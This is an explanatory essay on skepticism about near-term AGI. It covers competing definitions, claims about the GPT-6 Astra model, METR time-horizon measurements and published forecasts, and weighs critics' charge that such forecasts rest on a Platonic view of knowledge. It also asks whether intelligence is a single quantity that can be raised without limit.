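# Skepticism about near-term AGI and the Platonic view of knowledge

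## What do people claim when they say AGI is near?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most of the intellectual work that people do. Some leaders of the companies trying to build it, and some independent forecasters, expect it within a few years. Many of them expect that machines will then improve themselves, overtake human scientists and make discoveries far faster than people can. Critics dispute this on several grounds. Some object to the view of knowledge behind it, which they call Platonic. In this view, truths already exist and any mind clever enough can reach them by reasoning, so a cleverer machine would reach them sooner.

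People who say "AGI is near" can be making quite different predictions, because they disagree about what would count as AGI and what would follow from it. A good argument against one of these predictions may not apply to the others.

### Three definitions and one system

The physicist Mark Gubrud used the term AGI in a 1997 article on military technology, but almost nobody noticed. Around 2002 Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind, proposed it again as a book title, according to Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026). By then people were calling chess programs and spam filters "artificial intelligence", and Legg's circle wanted a name for the field's original ambition.

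OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defined AGI in economic terms in its 2018 charter, as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. As 吴 (2026) points out in *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？*, this definition is based on output and does not require consciousness or humanlike thinking.

Google DeepMind's researchers take a cognitive approach, grading a system separately on the range of tasks it can handle and how well it handles them. They distinguish five levels and test ten cognitive abilities.

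A third definition is based on how well a system learns, not on what it already knows. ARC Prize, a foundation that runs puzzle benchmarks for AI, counts a system as AGI if it can learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human.

Whether GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, counts as AGI depends on the definition. If breadth alone is enough, Astra is AGI, and so were much weaker models before it. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford argued as early as 2023 that AGI had arrived, because language models could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Musser explains this reasoning in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* by contrasting a pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow, with the first large language models, which were barely articulate but general.

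Astra probably falls short of OpenAI's own economic definition of AGI. OpenAI reported that it scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, but 41.4% on AutomationBench, which is closer to ordinary office work (AGI Society, *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI*, 2026). EconoTimes (2026) adds that OpenAI published no Astra result for GDPval, its own test of professional work. In a later and more telling test, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tried six models, including Astra's successor, on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the group's standard for its employees. One research group is a small sample of the economy, but a system that cannot yet do a job there is unlikely to outperform people at most paid work.

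The learning definition gives the least clear result. ARC-AGI-3, the foundation's current benchmark, puts a system in unfamiliar games without instructions, so it must work out the rules and the goal by acting. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% when the surrounding software let it carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 99.9% when OpenAI's adapter also preserved its hidden reasoning between steps. It used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. Astra is therefore about as efficient as a person at learning a new game, at least with the adapter. But Joscha Bach, one of the researchers who adopted the term AGI early, told Musser that a truly intelligent system should not have to consume the whole internet first. Whether Astra learns "as efficiently as a human" depends on whether its training is counted.

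### The announcements of September 2026

At the press briefing for Astra, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". When a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, he replied that the term no longer had a contractual role and was now a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). Three days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that "AGI has arrived." In the same post, he mentioned how many Nvidia systems had been used to train Astra and how many more were coming. The AGI Society noted that neither man offered a definition, a test or a threshold.

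The remark about contracts refers to a change in the agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI. Under the terms they agreed in October 2025, OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until an expert panel confirmed AGI, and the same finding could end Microsoft's access to OpenAI's research methods. Huxiu's *事实上，AGI不会按照我们想象的方式到来* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the companies replaced the AGI clause on revenue with fixed dates, so an executive can now say that AGI is here without affecting those payments. The article also reports a more definite forecast, which events could prove wrong. At the start of September, Elon Musk said that by the end of 2027 AI should be able to do all digital work, meaning every task that does not require changing the physical world by hand.

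Others were more cautious. 吴 reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called AGI an extremely ill-defined term shortly before the launch. ARC Prize warned against treating a perfect score on its benchmark as proof of AGI. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims made for language models, made the same point on launch day. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) accepts that the model looks like a genuine advance but predicts "loads of problems with open-ended real world tasks".

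### From AGI to superintelligence

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at virtually every cognitive task. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a study mainly by Google DeepMind researchers, sets a higher bar by requiring a system more capable than large organisations of people. Agüera y Arcas complains that many people now say AGI when they mean superintelligence.

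In 1965, the British mathematician I. J. Good published the classic argument that AGI would lead to superintelligence. He imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, such a machine could design a better one, which could do the same, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

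This loop is now called recursive self-improvement. AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do that research better. It can begin before any machine surpasses people at everything, since partial automation of research already feeds back into the next model. Some people expect an explosion for a mathematical reason. If a capability x grows in proportion to itself (dx/dt = kx), growth is exponential and each doubling takes the same time. If greater capability also raises the growth rate, so that dx/dt = kx², each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. This is hyperbolic growth, the original sense of the "singularity". Nothing physical grows without limit, and Genewein and colleagues expect frictions to bend the curve into an S at some point, but they add that nobody knows where that point lies for AI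 research.

The philosopher Dan Williams has separated the claims that usually travel together here. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, distinguishes:

- **imminent recursive self-improvement**, on which AI will within a few years do most of the work of building better AI, and progress will speed up dramatically;
- **imminent superintelligence**, on which that process will quickly yield systems far beyond the most capable humans at virtually every cognitive task;
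- **imminent transformation**, on which superintelligence will remake the world very soon after it arrives, perhaps packing a century of technological progress into a decade.

A critic can accept some of these claims and reject others. Someone may accept that AI will automate AI research but doubt that self-improvement will go far, if each improvement is harder to find than the last. Someone else may accept superintelligence but reject rapid transformation, because laboratories, factories and governments would still work at their own speed. Genewein and colleagues themselves warn that a superintelligence would not be omnipotent and might not be able to cure ageing. Rejecting self-improvement does not rule out superintelligence, because they also describe other routes to it, including scale and large collectives of AI agents.

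The objection about knowledge applies most directly to the claim of imminent transformation, which requires AI to turn thinking into discoveries about the world. It can also apply to self-improvement, because AI researchers learn by running experiments too. Williams, who is broadly sympathetic to the sceptics, thinks their best arguments concern speed and scale. On this view, self-improvement may come more slowly and superintelligence may be patchier than enthusiasts expect, but they are right about the overall direction. Not every critic would make such a large concession.

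### What AI can do, and how METR measures it

As of December 2026, AI has helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, and has found thousands of previously unknown security flaws in widely used software. It has translated a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks. Huxiu reports that it has also run a small shop in San Francisco, where it fell behind on the rent, approved leave indiscriminately and lost $62,000 in four months.

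The most widely cited attempt to put such abilities on one scale comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR measures an AI system's time horizon, which is how long a task takes skilled people when the system has a 50% chance of completing it. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays professionals to attempt tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs an AI system six times on each task and fits a curve to the results. The curve gives the chance of success at a task that takes people time t as 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β), where β sets how fast success falls off as tasks get longer. The time horizon is h, since the chance is one half when t = h.

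A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours, though people often misread it as the time the AI spends working. AI is usually several times faster than people at the tasks it completes. The person in the comparison is a capable newcomer with no background in the project, who is slower than a colleague who knows it well. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, not the odds on each one. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, and among tasks of roughly that length it always solved about a third, never solved another third and was erratic on the rest. Requiring a higher success rate also shortens the horizon. By Huxiu's account, GPT-6 Astra's horizon falls from 12 hours at 50% reliability to 70 minutes at 80%.

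*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Bloom, Broadley and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure in March 2025, when the best models had a horizon of about 50 minutes. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's results on 20 November 2026, using a set of tasks that now includes much longer ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. If that pace held for another year, the horizon would grow tenfold, to about ten working weeks. Arguments for short timelines rely heavily on this simple calculation.

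The growth rate of METR's time horizons looks more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with the uncertainty in human completion times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a plausible systematic error in the human times would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Increasing the horizon by the same factor is also not always equally difficult. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are nearly equally hard for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

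The more serious doubt is about work that no program can grade. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with figures from OpenAI and Google on the work AI does inside those companies, and finds the extrapolated horizons 33 and 41 times too long at 80% reliability. METR also says that its tasks are much cleaner than real work. The trend is good evidence of fast progress on well-specified technical tasks, but weak evidence about when an AI could run a research programme.

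### The current forecasts

A timeline is a forecast of when AGI or superintelligence will arrive. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose members include Daniel Kokotajlo, has some of the shortest timelines. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) moved the group's dates earlier on 10 November, mainly because METR estimated that AI was already speeding up research at the company Anthropic. Until then, even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given the superhuman AI researcher only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The later dates below come from *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND.

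| Forecaster | Date of forecast | What has to arrive | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | A superhuman AI researcher: a company would rather keep only its AIs than only the world's best human researchers | Likely during 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks, able to automate all white-collar work | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
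| Elon Musk | September 2026 | AI that can do all digital work | By the end of 2027 |
| Prediction markets and models based on computing power, in Sarma and colleagues | Early 2026 | AGI, variously defined | Central estimates in the 2030s |
| Survey of AI researchers, in Sarma and colleagues | 2023 | Machines that outperform humans at every task | Median 2047 |
| The same survey | 2023 | Full automation of labour | Median 2116 |

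The table makes the two ends look more comparable than they are. The survey is three years old and predates nearly all the progress described above. Its median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was already 13 years earlier than in the survey a year before. The sceptics of late 2026 are reluctant to name dates. Williams argues for a slower and more uneven course without giving a year, which makes that position safer and harder to check.

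Definitions account for much of the spread in forecasts. Researchers in the 2023 survey put full automation of labour 69 years after machines that outperform humans at every task, although such machines would seem to lead to full automation fairly soon. Sarma and colleagues explain that full automation also requires the economy to put the machines to use. They also report that wording alone can shift an answer by ten to fifteen years. But they do not think definitions explain everything, because people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, still come to very different conclusions about when AGI will arrive.

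## What is the Platonic view of knowledge, and does anyone hold it?

The Platonic view of knowledge is that there is a fixed stock of truths that one can reach by reasoning. It is named after Plato, who wrote the best-known scene of a person reaching a truth that nobody had taught him. The view implies that human discoverers mainly lack cleverness. Someone who thinks discovery depends mostly on experiments, equipment and practice will expect less from a cleverer machine.

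### The boy in the *Meno*

Plato's dialogue *Meno*, from the early fourth century BC, opens with Meno asking Socrates whether virtue can be taught. Socrates replies that he does not even know what virtue is. Meno offers a list, with one virtue for a man, another for a woman, and others for children and the old. Socrates rejects the list because he wants the one feature that makes them all virtues. Meno cannot supply it, and asks how anyone can search for a thing they do not know, since they would not recognise it even if they came across it.

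Socrates answers with the doctrine of recollection. The soul is immortal and has already learned everything, so what people call learning is remembering. Since everything in nature is related, someone who recollects one thing can find all the rest.

To demonstrate, Socrates calls over an enslaved boy who has never studied geometry. Socrates draws a square with sides of two feet and an area of four square feet, and asks how long the sides of a square with twice the area would be. The boy says four feet, but that square has an area of sixteen. He tries three feet, which gives nine, and then admits that he does not know. Socrates puts four of the original squares together to make the square of sixteen, and draws a diagonal across each one. The four diagonals form a tilted square in the middle. It contains half of each small square, so its area is half of sixteen, or eight. The boy sees that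 the side he needs is the diagonal of the original square.

Socrates insists that he only asked questions. Readers have long objected that he asked leading questions and drew the decisive lines in the diagram himself. Still, the boy could check each step without measuring anything or taking anyone's word for it.

Geometry is the most favourable case for learning by reasoning, and the same dialogue contains a much less favourable one. Socrates later compares a guide who knows the road to the city of Larissa with one who has never travelled it but guesses it correctly. Socrates could not have taught the boy that road by asking him questions.

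Socrates uses the two guides to separate knowledge from true opinion. Both would get a traveller to Larissa, but a true opinion tends to slip away until its holder ties it down by working out why it is true. Critics have since connected two ideas in the *Meno* with AI. One is that a mind can reach new truths by reasoning, and the other is that people who really know something can state it explicitly, as a definition or a reason.

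### Dreyfus's line from Plato to early AI

The American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, the best-known early critic of AI, traced the demand that knowledge be stated explicitly to Plato. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), he suggested that the story of AI might begin around 450 BC, with the conversation in Plato's *Euthyphro*. Socrates there asks a self-appointed expert on religion for a standard that would sort pious acts from impious ones. Dreyfus read this as a request for what computer scientists call an effective procedure, a set of steps that anyone can follow without judgement. On his reading, Plato then applied the same standard to all knowledge, so a cook who works by taste and cannot state a rule has a knack rather than knowledge.

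In the seventeenth century Thomas Hobbes added the idea that reasoning is a kind of calculation. Gottfried Leibniz planned a universal symbolic language that would assign a number to every concept, so that people who disagreed could calculate who was right. He knew that craftsmen had skills nobody had written down, but he thought somebody could, because practice was only a more complicated kind of theory. In the nineteenth century George Boole turned logic into algebra, which digital computers could later carry out. In 1976 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI, proposed that a system that manipulates symbols according to rules has everything that general intelligence requires. Dreyfus saw their research programme as the practical test of a very old theory, and expected it to fail because skilled people mostly do not follow rules.

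This history applies well to the AI of the 1960s and 1970s, when programmers typed in the facts and rules, but poorly to present systems, because a language model learns from examples instead of rules that someone wrote. Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart recognised the difference in 1988, when they wrote that neural networks might behave intelligently without having any theory of their subject. But part of the old worry remains, because a model that learns from recorded material starts with whatever people managed to record.

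### Who calls whom a Platonist

"Platonic" is a label that critics apply to others, and in the clearest recent case the dispute was about intelligence, not knowledge. The blogger Scott Alexander, who takes the prospect of superintelligence seriously, replied to a Twitter post on the subject in *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (Astral Codex Ten, July 2023). He argued that an intelligence explosion requires intelligence to exist only in the loose way that strength does, not as a Platonic essence. When people say that Mike Tyson is stronger than someone's grandmother, they mean that he would beat her at many tasks that tend to go together. If a tightly sealed box contained steroids, anyone strong enough to open it could become stronger still, and people could understand this without a theory of the essence of strength.

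That is a good answer to the accusation about intelligence, but it doesn't address the one about knowledge. A machine could keep getting more intelligent in Alexander's sense and still need facts that were not in anything it had read.

Critics who do object to the theory of knowledge usually blame someone other than Plato. The technology writer Kevin Kelly coined "thinkism" for the belief that greater intelligence alone can solve problems. First Things' *AI Doesn't Know What It's Doing* traces AI's picture of knowing to David Hume, the eighteenth-century empiricist who held that all ideas derive from sense impressions. ToKCast's *AI and Philosophy of Science* (2025) blames a belief in "Bayesian reasoning", the use of probability theory to update beliefs on evidence. It finds this belief in the work of Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two leading writers on superintelligence, and in the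 scenario *AI 2027*.

These diagnoses conflict. Hume's theory is nearly the opposite of recollection, since it holds that all the mind's materials come from the senses. A Bayesian reasoner also learns nothing without evidence. The First Things essay is closer to Plato than the people it criticizes, because it treats abstract entities as real and objects that computers cannot grasp them. It faults AI researchers for not being Platonic enough. Tracing the philosophical origins of the AGI forecasts therefore settles little. It is more useful to test the criticism by writing out the reasoning behind the forecasts to see what assumptions it needs.

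### The argument in four premises

The reasoning from the Platonic view to rapid machine discovery can be set out like this:

1. There are truths that do not depend on anyone's knowing them.
2. Reasoning from what people have already recorded can reach most of the valuable truths that nobody yet knows.
3. Intelligence limits how well anyone can reason, and it is a quantity that can rise far beyond the human level.
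4. Machines will soon have that much intelligence.

Therefore machines will soon outpace humans in discovery.

This is a reconstruction, and proponents usually state only parts of it. Premise 3, on intelligence as a quantity, is the easiest to find in their own words. *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* (Brock, 2026) quotes OpenAI's Sam Altman as writing that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources that go into it, which would mean each tenfold increase in resources adds the same amount of intelligence. Premise 4, on timing, appears in forecasts. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, said in May 2026 that AGI could come by 2029, according to *Intelligence You Can't Solve It With The Same Thing That Created It*.

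Premise 2, on reasoning from records, often goes unstated. In his talk *Superintelligence* (Idle Words, 2016), the programmer Maciej Cegłowski listed the premises that Bostrom's case for an intelligence explosion needs. They cover the existence of thinking minds, physics, the range of possible minds, the speed of computers and self-improvement. Although Cegłowski was a hostile critic looking for weak points, he listed no premise about how a mind comes to know things about the world.

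I. J. Good's original argument has the same gap. People generally cite Good's paper for a single paragraph, as jefftk (2026) notes in *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. The paragraph begins with machines that design better machines and ends by calling the first of them "the *last* invention that man need ever make". This moves from one kind of engineering to every kind of invention, including medicines and materials, and assumes that a mind good at designing minds will also be good at finding out everything else. Good built that assumption into his definition of the machine, which surpasses people at all intellectual activities. But even a machine that surpasses people at the intellectual part of medicine can produce new medicines only as fast as the rest of medicine allows.

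### Why critics can accept premise 1

The claim that truths exist whether or not anyone knows them is ordinary realism. When Kelly says that only experiments will show how a cell ages, he assumes there is a fact about how it ages. In *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence I*, Thomas (2025) criticizes mainstream AI, drawing on the view of the philosopher Karl Popper and the physicist David Deutsch that knowledge grows through bold guesses and correcting errors. Thomas is also a realist, and defines explanatory knowledge partly as knowledge of mechanisms in a reality that nobody observes directly.

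Giving up realism would not help the sceptics much anyway. If inquirers partly make truths, then faster inquirers might simply make more of them.

Christopher Kempes and David Krakauer come closer than most to questioning the idea of a single stock of truths. In *Science After Super Intelligence* (Nautilus, 2026), they compare superintelligence to an alien that lands on Earth already knowing everything scientists hope to discover. People might need generations to learn what it knew, and some of its knowledge might not overlap with ours, for cultural and philosophical reasons. They also say that science aims at understanding as well as useful solutions. These are reasons to think that human scientists would still have plenty to do, but not that the alien would be slow to find a cure or a better battery.

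The economist Tyler Cowen goes further. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that turning up "the dial on smarts" might never unite general relativity with quantum mechanics, in a conversation partly reproduced in Economist Writing Every Day's *Is the universe legible to intelligence* (2024). He said that some problems may have no answer and that "maybe the universe isn't that legible". This remark combines two possibilities. A question may have no answer, so that there is no truth to discover, or it may have an answer that no reasoner can extract from the available evidence. In the second case, realism is correct and premise 2 fails, at least for that question.

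Mathematical Platonism is a different and stronger doctrine, on which numbers and sets exist outside space and time whether or not anyone thinks about them. It offers premise 2 no support. The philosopher Paul Benacerraf pointed out in 1973 that if numbers have no causal contact with us, it is hard to explain how anyone knows anything about them. Kurt Gödel had already shown in 1931 that a mathematical truth can exist without being reachable by proof from a given set of axioms. This happens with any consistent set of axioms that a computer could list and that is strong enough for basic arithmetic. Machine mathematics also does not depend on Platonism. A person who regards numbers as useful fictions can accept a machine's proof, because checking it does not require an opinion on whether numbers exist.

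### A strong and a weak form of premise 2

The step from realism to rapid discovery depends on premise 2, and two well-known sceptics accept nearly everything else. Kelly thinks a machine smarter than people could well arrive by 2045, and Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, expects one within about a decade. But in *2023*, an essay written in 2026 despite its title, Ball denies that such a machine could work out most interesting things from first principles. "Intelligence is not knowledge", Ball writes, and strongly doubts that a baby with an IQ of 1,000, brought up by Aristotle in ancient Greece, would invent all of modern science within a few decades.

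The example is persuasive against reasoning from almost nothing, but it is weaker against premise 2, because a machine in 2026 starts with the records of modern science. Ball has another example that avoids this problem. Suppose that a dry planet is about to acquire an atmosphere and rain, and someone asks a superintelligence to say exactly where every river and lake will be in fifty years. Ball thinks no calculation could produce the answer faster than the rivers and lakes form, a property that the scientist Stephen Wolfram calls computational irreducibility. There is a truth about the rivers, but the only way to learn it is to wait. This shows clearly that premise 1 does not imply premise 2, but it does not show how many valuable truths can be learned only by waiting. The example depends on asking for the exact course of every river. A rough forecast from the shape of the mountains would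 be possible, and it might be very useful to an engineer choosing where to build a dam.

Much of the disagreement comes from treating two claims as one:

- The **strong form** of premise 2 is that reasoning from existing records can reach most valuable unknown truths with little or no new observation.
- The **weak form** is that better reasoning gets much more out of existing records and out of each new observation, so that discovery needs fewer and better-chosen experiments.

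How much a machine that reasons faster speeds up discovery depends on how much experimental time its reasoning saves. Suppose that a discovery takes people R years of reasoning followed by E years of experiments. A machine reasons k times faster, and its better reasoning cuts the experimental time by a factor of m, so it needs R/k + E/m years. Let R be 2 and E be 8, so that people need ten years, and let k be so large that reasoning takes almost no time. If the machine needs all the same experiments (m = 1), the discovery still takes eight years, and the machine is only 1.25 times as fast as people. If it needs a quarter of the experimental time (m = 4), it finishes in two years and is five times as fast. The strong form amounts to saying that m has no practical limit, so the ten years shrink to almost nothing.

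These numbers are illustrative, and the proportions vary widely between fields. A proof in pure mathematics may involve no experiments, in which case the weak and strong forms give the same result. A trial of an anti-ageing drug consists mostly of waiting. Experimental time can also fall for reasons unrelated to the theory of knowledge. For example, Ball has long argued for automated laboratories that would run thousands of experiments in parallel.

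### The Platonic representation hypothesis

In 2024, the AI researcher Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which is about what happens inside neural networks, though it might look like evidence for premise 2. A network f turns each input x into a list of numbers, f(x), its internal representation of that input. Two networks may use completely different numbers for the same photograph, so Huh and colleagues compared which inputs each network treats as similar. One can measure the similarity of two inputs as the product f(x) · f(x′), which is large when the two lists point the same way, and fill in a table of these products for each network. The hypothesis is that as models and their training data grow, the tables of different networks become more alike, because all the networks are approaching the same statistical model of reality. Orange Business'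 *What If AI Has as Much to Do with Mathematics* gives the example that a model trained only on text ends up arranging colours much as a model trained only on images does.

If the hypothesis is true, it is a striking fact about learning and fits well with realism. But the hypothesis is that different models extract the same structure from data, whereas Premise 2 requires them to get from the data to truths that nobody has found. Huh and colleagues could be right about convergence even if every model missed the same truths.

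Thomas identifies one such gap, using a standard result from the study of causation. Suppose records show that two events, X and Y, each happen half the time and always together. X might cause Y, Y might cause X, or something else might cause both. The records would be the same in all three cases, but the effect of stepping in to make X happen would differ. If X causes Y, Y would always follow. In the other two cases, Y would still happen only half the time. Any method that uses only the records must give the same answer in all three cases, so it must sometimes be wrong, and greater intelligence cannot change that. Thomas also suspects that the networks resemble each other partly because researchers train them in similar ways.

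The result about causes is proven, and it refutes the strong form of premise 2 for any causal question on which the only records come from passive observation. But the scientific literature is full of experiments in which somebody made X happen, so a machine that reads those reports has evidence about causes as well as correlations. The proof doesn't establish how many important questions the existing experiments could already settle.

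### Do the proponents need the strong form?

Some believers in superintelligence have written as if they hold the Platonic view. Ball reports Yudkowsky's claim that a superintelligence could infer relativity from a few frames of a falling apple, though Yudkowsky's "That Alien Message" (2008) says only that it would be considering relativity as a hypothesis. Kelly's *Thinkism*, the Technium essay that introduced the term, quotes an older scenario from believers in the singularity. A new superintelligence solves the design of artificial proteins in a few hours, orders some by email from commercial laboratories, and within two days has a device that can build more advanced nanotechnology. This scenario includes laboratory work, so it doesn't rely on reasoning alone, but it allows for no failed experiments. The first batch of proteins has to work, so the machine must have learned everything relevant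 about their behaviour from records that human chemists had already made.

DeepMind's old slogan, "Solve intelligence, then use that to solve everything else", sounds just as strong, but the company's practice has been closer to the weak form. AlphaFold, its best-known scientific system, learned to predict the shapes of proteins from structures that laboratories had spent decades determining.

Other proponents rely on the weak form. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, expects AI to compress decades of biology into a few years, but he lists the speed of experiments and the lack of data among the limits. When Cowen raised the point about legibility, Patel suggested that billions of copies of an AI could form a decentralised order, with practical knowledge spread among them much as it is among people in an economy. He did not claim that one brilliant mind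 would solve the problem. Alexander's examples of past intelligence explosions also depend on accumulating experience as much as on reasoning about it. Writing, for instance, made people more capable by letting them pass on what others had learned.

So some people do hold the view the critics describe, but most of the serious case for rapid discovery does not depend on it. The strong form matters for stories in which the world changes within days of a superintelligence's arrival. Longer forecasts can do without it, but they still need the weak form to deliver a large gain. Williams describes imminent transformation as a century of technological progress in a decade, which means discovery and its application would run ten times as fast. In the ten-year example above, a tenfold gain would require the machine to cut eight years of experiments to one.

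## Is intelligence a single quantity that can be raised without limit?

A machine that cuts eight years of experiments to one year must reason much better than any human scientist. Premise 3 is that such a machine is possible, because intelligence is a quantity that can rise far beyond the human level. Some critics deny that intelligence is a single quantity. Others doubt that it can far exceed that of the best human minds.

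### Kelly's case against the ladder

Kevin Kelly's 2017 Technium essay, *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, argues that intelligence is not a single quantity and cannot be raised without limit. Kelly criticizes a graph in Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* that puts a small animal near the bottom of a line and a genius near the top, as if a machine had only to keep climbing. He compares this to the old picture of evolution as a ladder with humans at the top. He prefers to draw life as a disk, with the earliest organisms at the centre and every living species on the rim, because bacteria and people have been evolving for equally long. He thinks minds have branched in the same way. Nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse, a squirrel and an octopus by intelligence. A squirrel can remember where it left several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but it is less intelligent in other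 ways.

Kelly also argues from engineering that no design can be the best at everything, so a general mind will lose to specialised ones, much as a Swiss army knife loses to a proper saw. This is a good argument about a single design with a fixed supply of parts and energy. It constrains a data centre less, because a data centre can run a general model that calls a chess engine or a protein-structure predictor when needed. Kelly observes that machines as a class outdo human bodies, but that no single machine beats an average person at everything physical. However, programs are much easier to combine than trucks and lathes.

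Kelly's argument about limits is weaker. He infers that reason is finite because temperature and speed are, and asks why humans could not already be at the maximum. But a finite limit can be a long way off. The speed of light, for example, is about 25 million times the speed of the fastest sprinter. The human brain runs on about twenty watts and has to fit through a birth canal, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if evolution had reached the limit of reasoning under those conditions. For the forecasts to hold, intelligence doesn't have to be unlimited, but it does have to be able to go far beyond the human level.

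Kelly also found no evidence in 2017 that AI was improving exponentially by any measure, though the resources going into it were growing exponentially. Ray Kurzweil, the best-known forecaster of a technological singularity, wrote to him that each further level of ability takes exponentially more computation, which resembles Altman's later formula of intelligence as the logarithm of resources. METR's time horizon, which measures the length of technical tasks AI can complete, now doubles every few months, so at least one measure of what AI can do is growing exponentially. But Kelly would deny that task length is the same as intelligence.

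### What "three times smarter" could mean

In *Austrian economics and AI scaling*, a Marginal Revolution post from November 2024, Tyler Cowen writes that it makes little sense to call something "3x smarter" than before. He grew up reading Friedrich Hayek, Michael Polanyi and other thinkers who saw knowledge as a matter of how the parts of a system fit together. On that view, nobody can assess how smart one part is by looking at it alone. Cowen thinks both the utopians and the doomsters have missed this. He is still bullish on AI because the field is attracting talented and ambitious people.

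A simpler objection to such multiples is that "three times as much" makes sense only on a scale with a true zero. A day at 30°C is not three times as hot as a day at 10°C, because 0°C is just the freezing point of water. IQ is even less suitable because, as Legg and Hutter (2007) explain in *Universal Intelligence*, a modern score only shows where someone stands in a population with an average of 100. On the usual scale, the baby with an IQ of 1,000 in Dean Ball's thought experiment would be 60 standard deviations above average, and no population is large enough to make that score meaningful.

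But things can be ranked without units. People knew fire was hotter than ice long before anyone made a thermometer. Cowen's point is a good reason to distrust graphs with "intelligence" on the vertical axis, but it doesn't rule out a machine that is smarter than everyone.

### Strange intelligence

The philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel doubt that systems can even be ranked by intelligence. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) treats intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and as more general the wider the range of those goals and environments. To turn that into one number, someone would have to list all the types of task, decide how much each counts, and combine the scores. One way of doing this might give a system a score of 3.56, and another, about equally plausible, might give a very different result.

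Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to have "strange intelligence", superhuman in some areas and subhuman in others, with errors that few people would make. An image classifier might mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle. If intelligence were a single scale, that error would place the classifier far below a child. They treat it instead as a blind spot, comparable to the human weakness for optical illusions. So neither one silly mistake nor a high IQ score is enough to show whether a system has general intelligence.

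The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes the same unevenness in *Jagged Intelligence*, an essay in The Yale Review. In people, one skill often predicts similar skills, but Mitchell argues that in AI it does not. In one of her examples, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, when five of them are smaller than average. The answer is 190, since the size of the five doesn't matter. Researchers at Apple found that every model they tried did substantially worse when problems included irrelevant remarks like this. Those models are now old, but GPT-6 Astra is still far better at very hard mathematics than at office tasks. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), Mitchell proposes adapting the methods that psychologists use to study babies and animals, whose minds are also alien to the experimenter.

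### Three systems and five tasks

A small example shows how far these objections reach. Suppose that three AI systems take five tests, each marked out of 100.

| Task | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proving theorems | 95 | 60 | 97 |
| Writing software | 90 | 65 | 92 |
| Interpreting cluttered photographs | 50 | 85 | 88 |
| Running a small shop | 30 | 80 | 85 |
| Planning experiments | 65 | 75 | 80 |

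If all five tasks count equally, B beats A by 73 to 66. If theorems and software count for 35% each and the other tasks for 10% each, A beats B by about 79 to 68. Neither set of weights is correct, so there is no fact about which system is more intelligent overall. Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right about cases like this.

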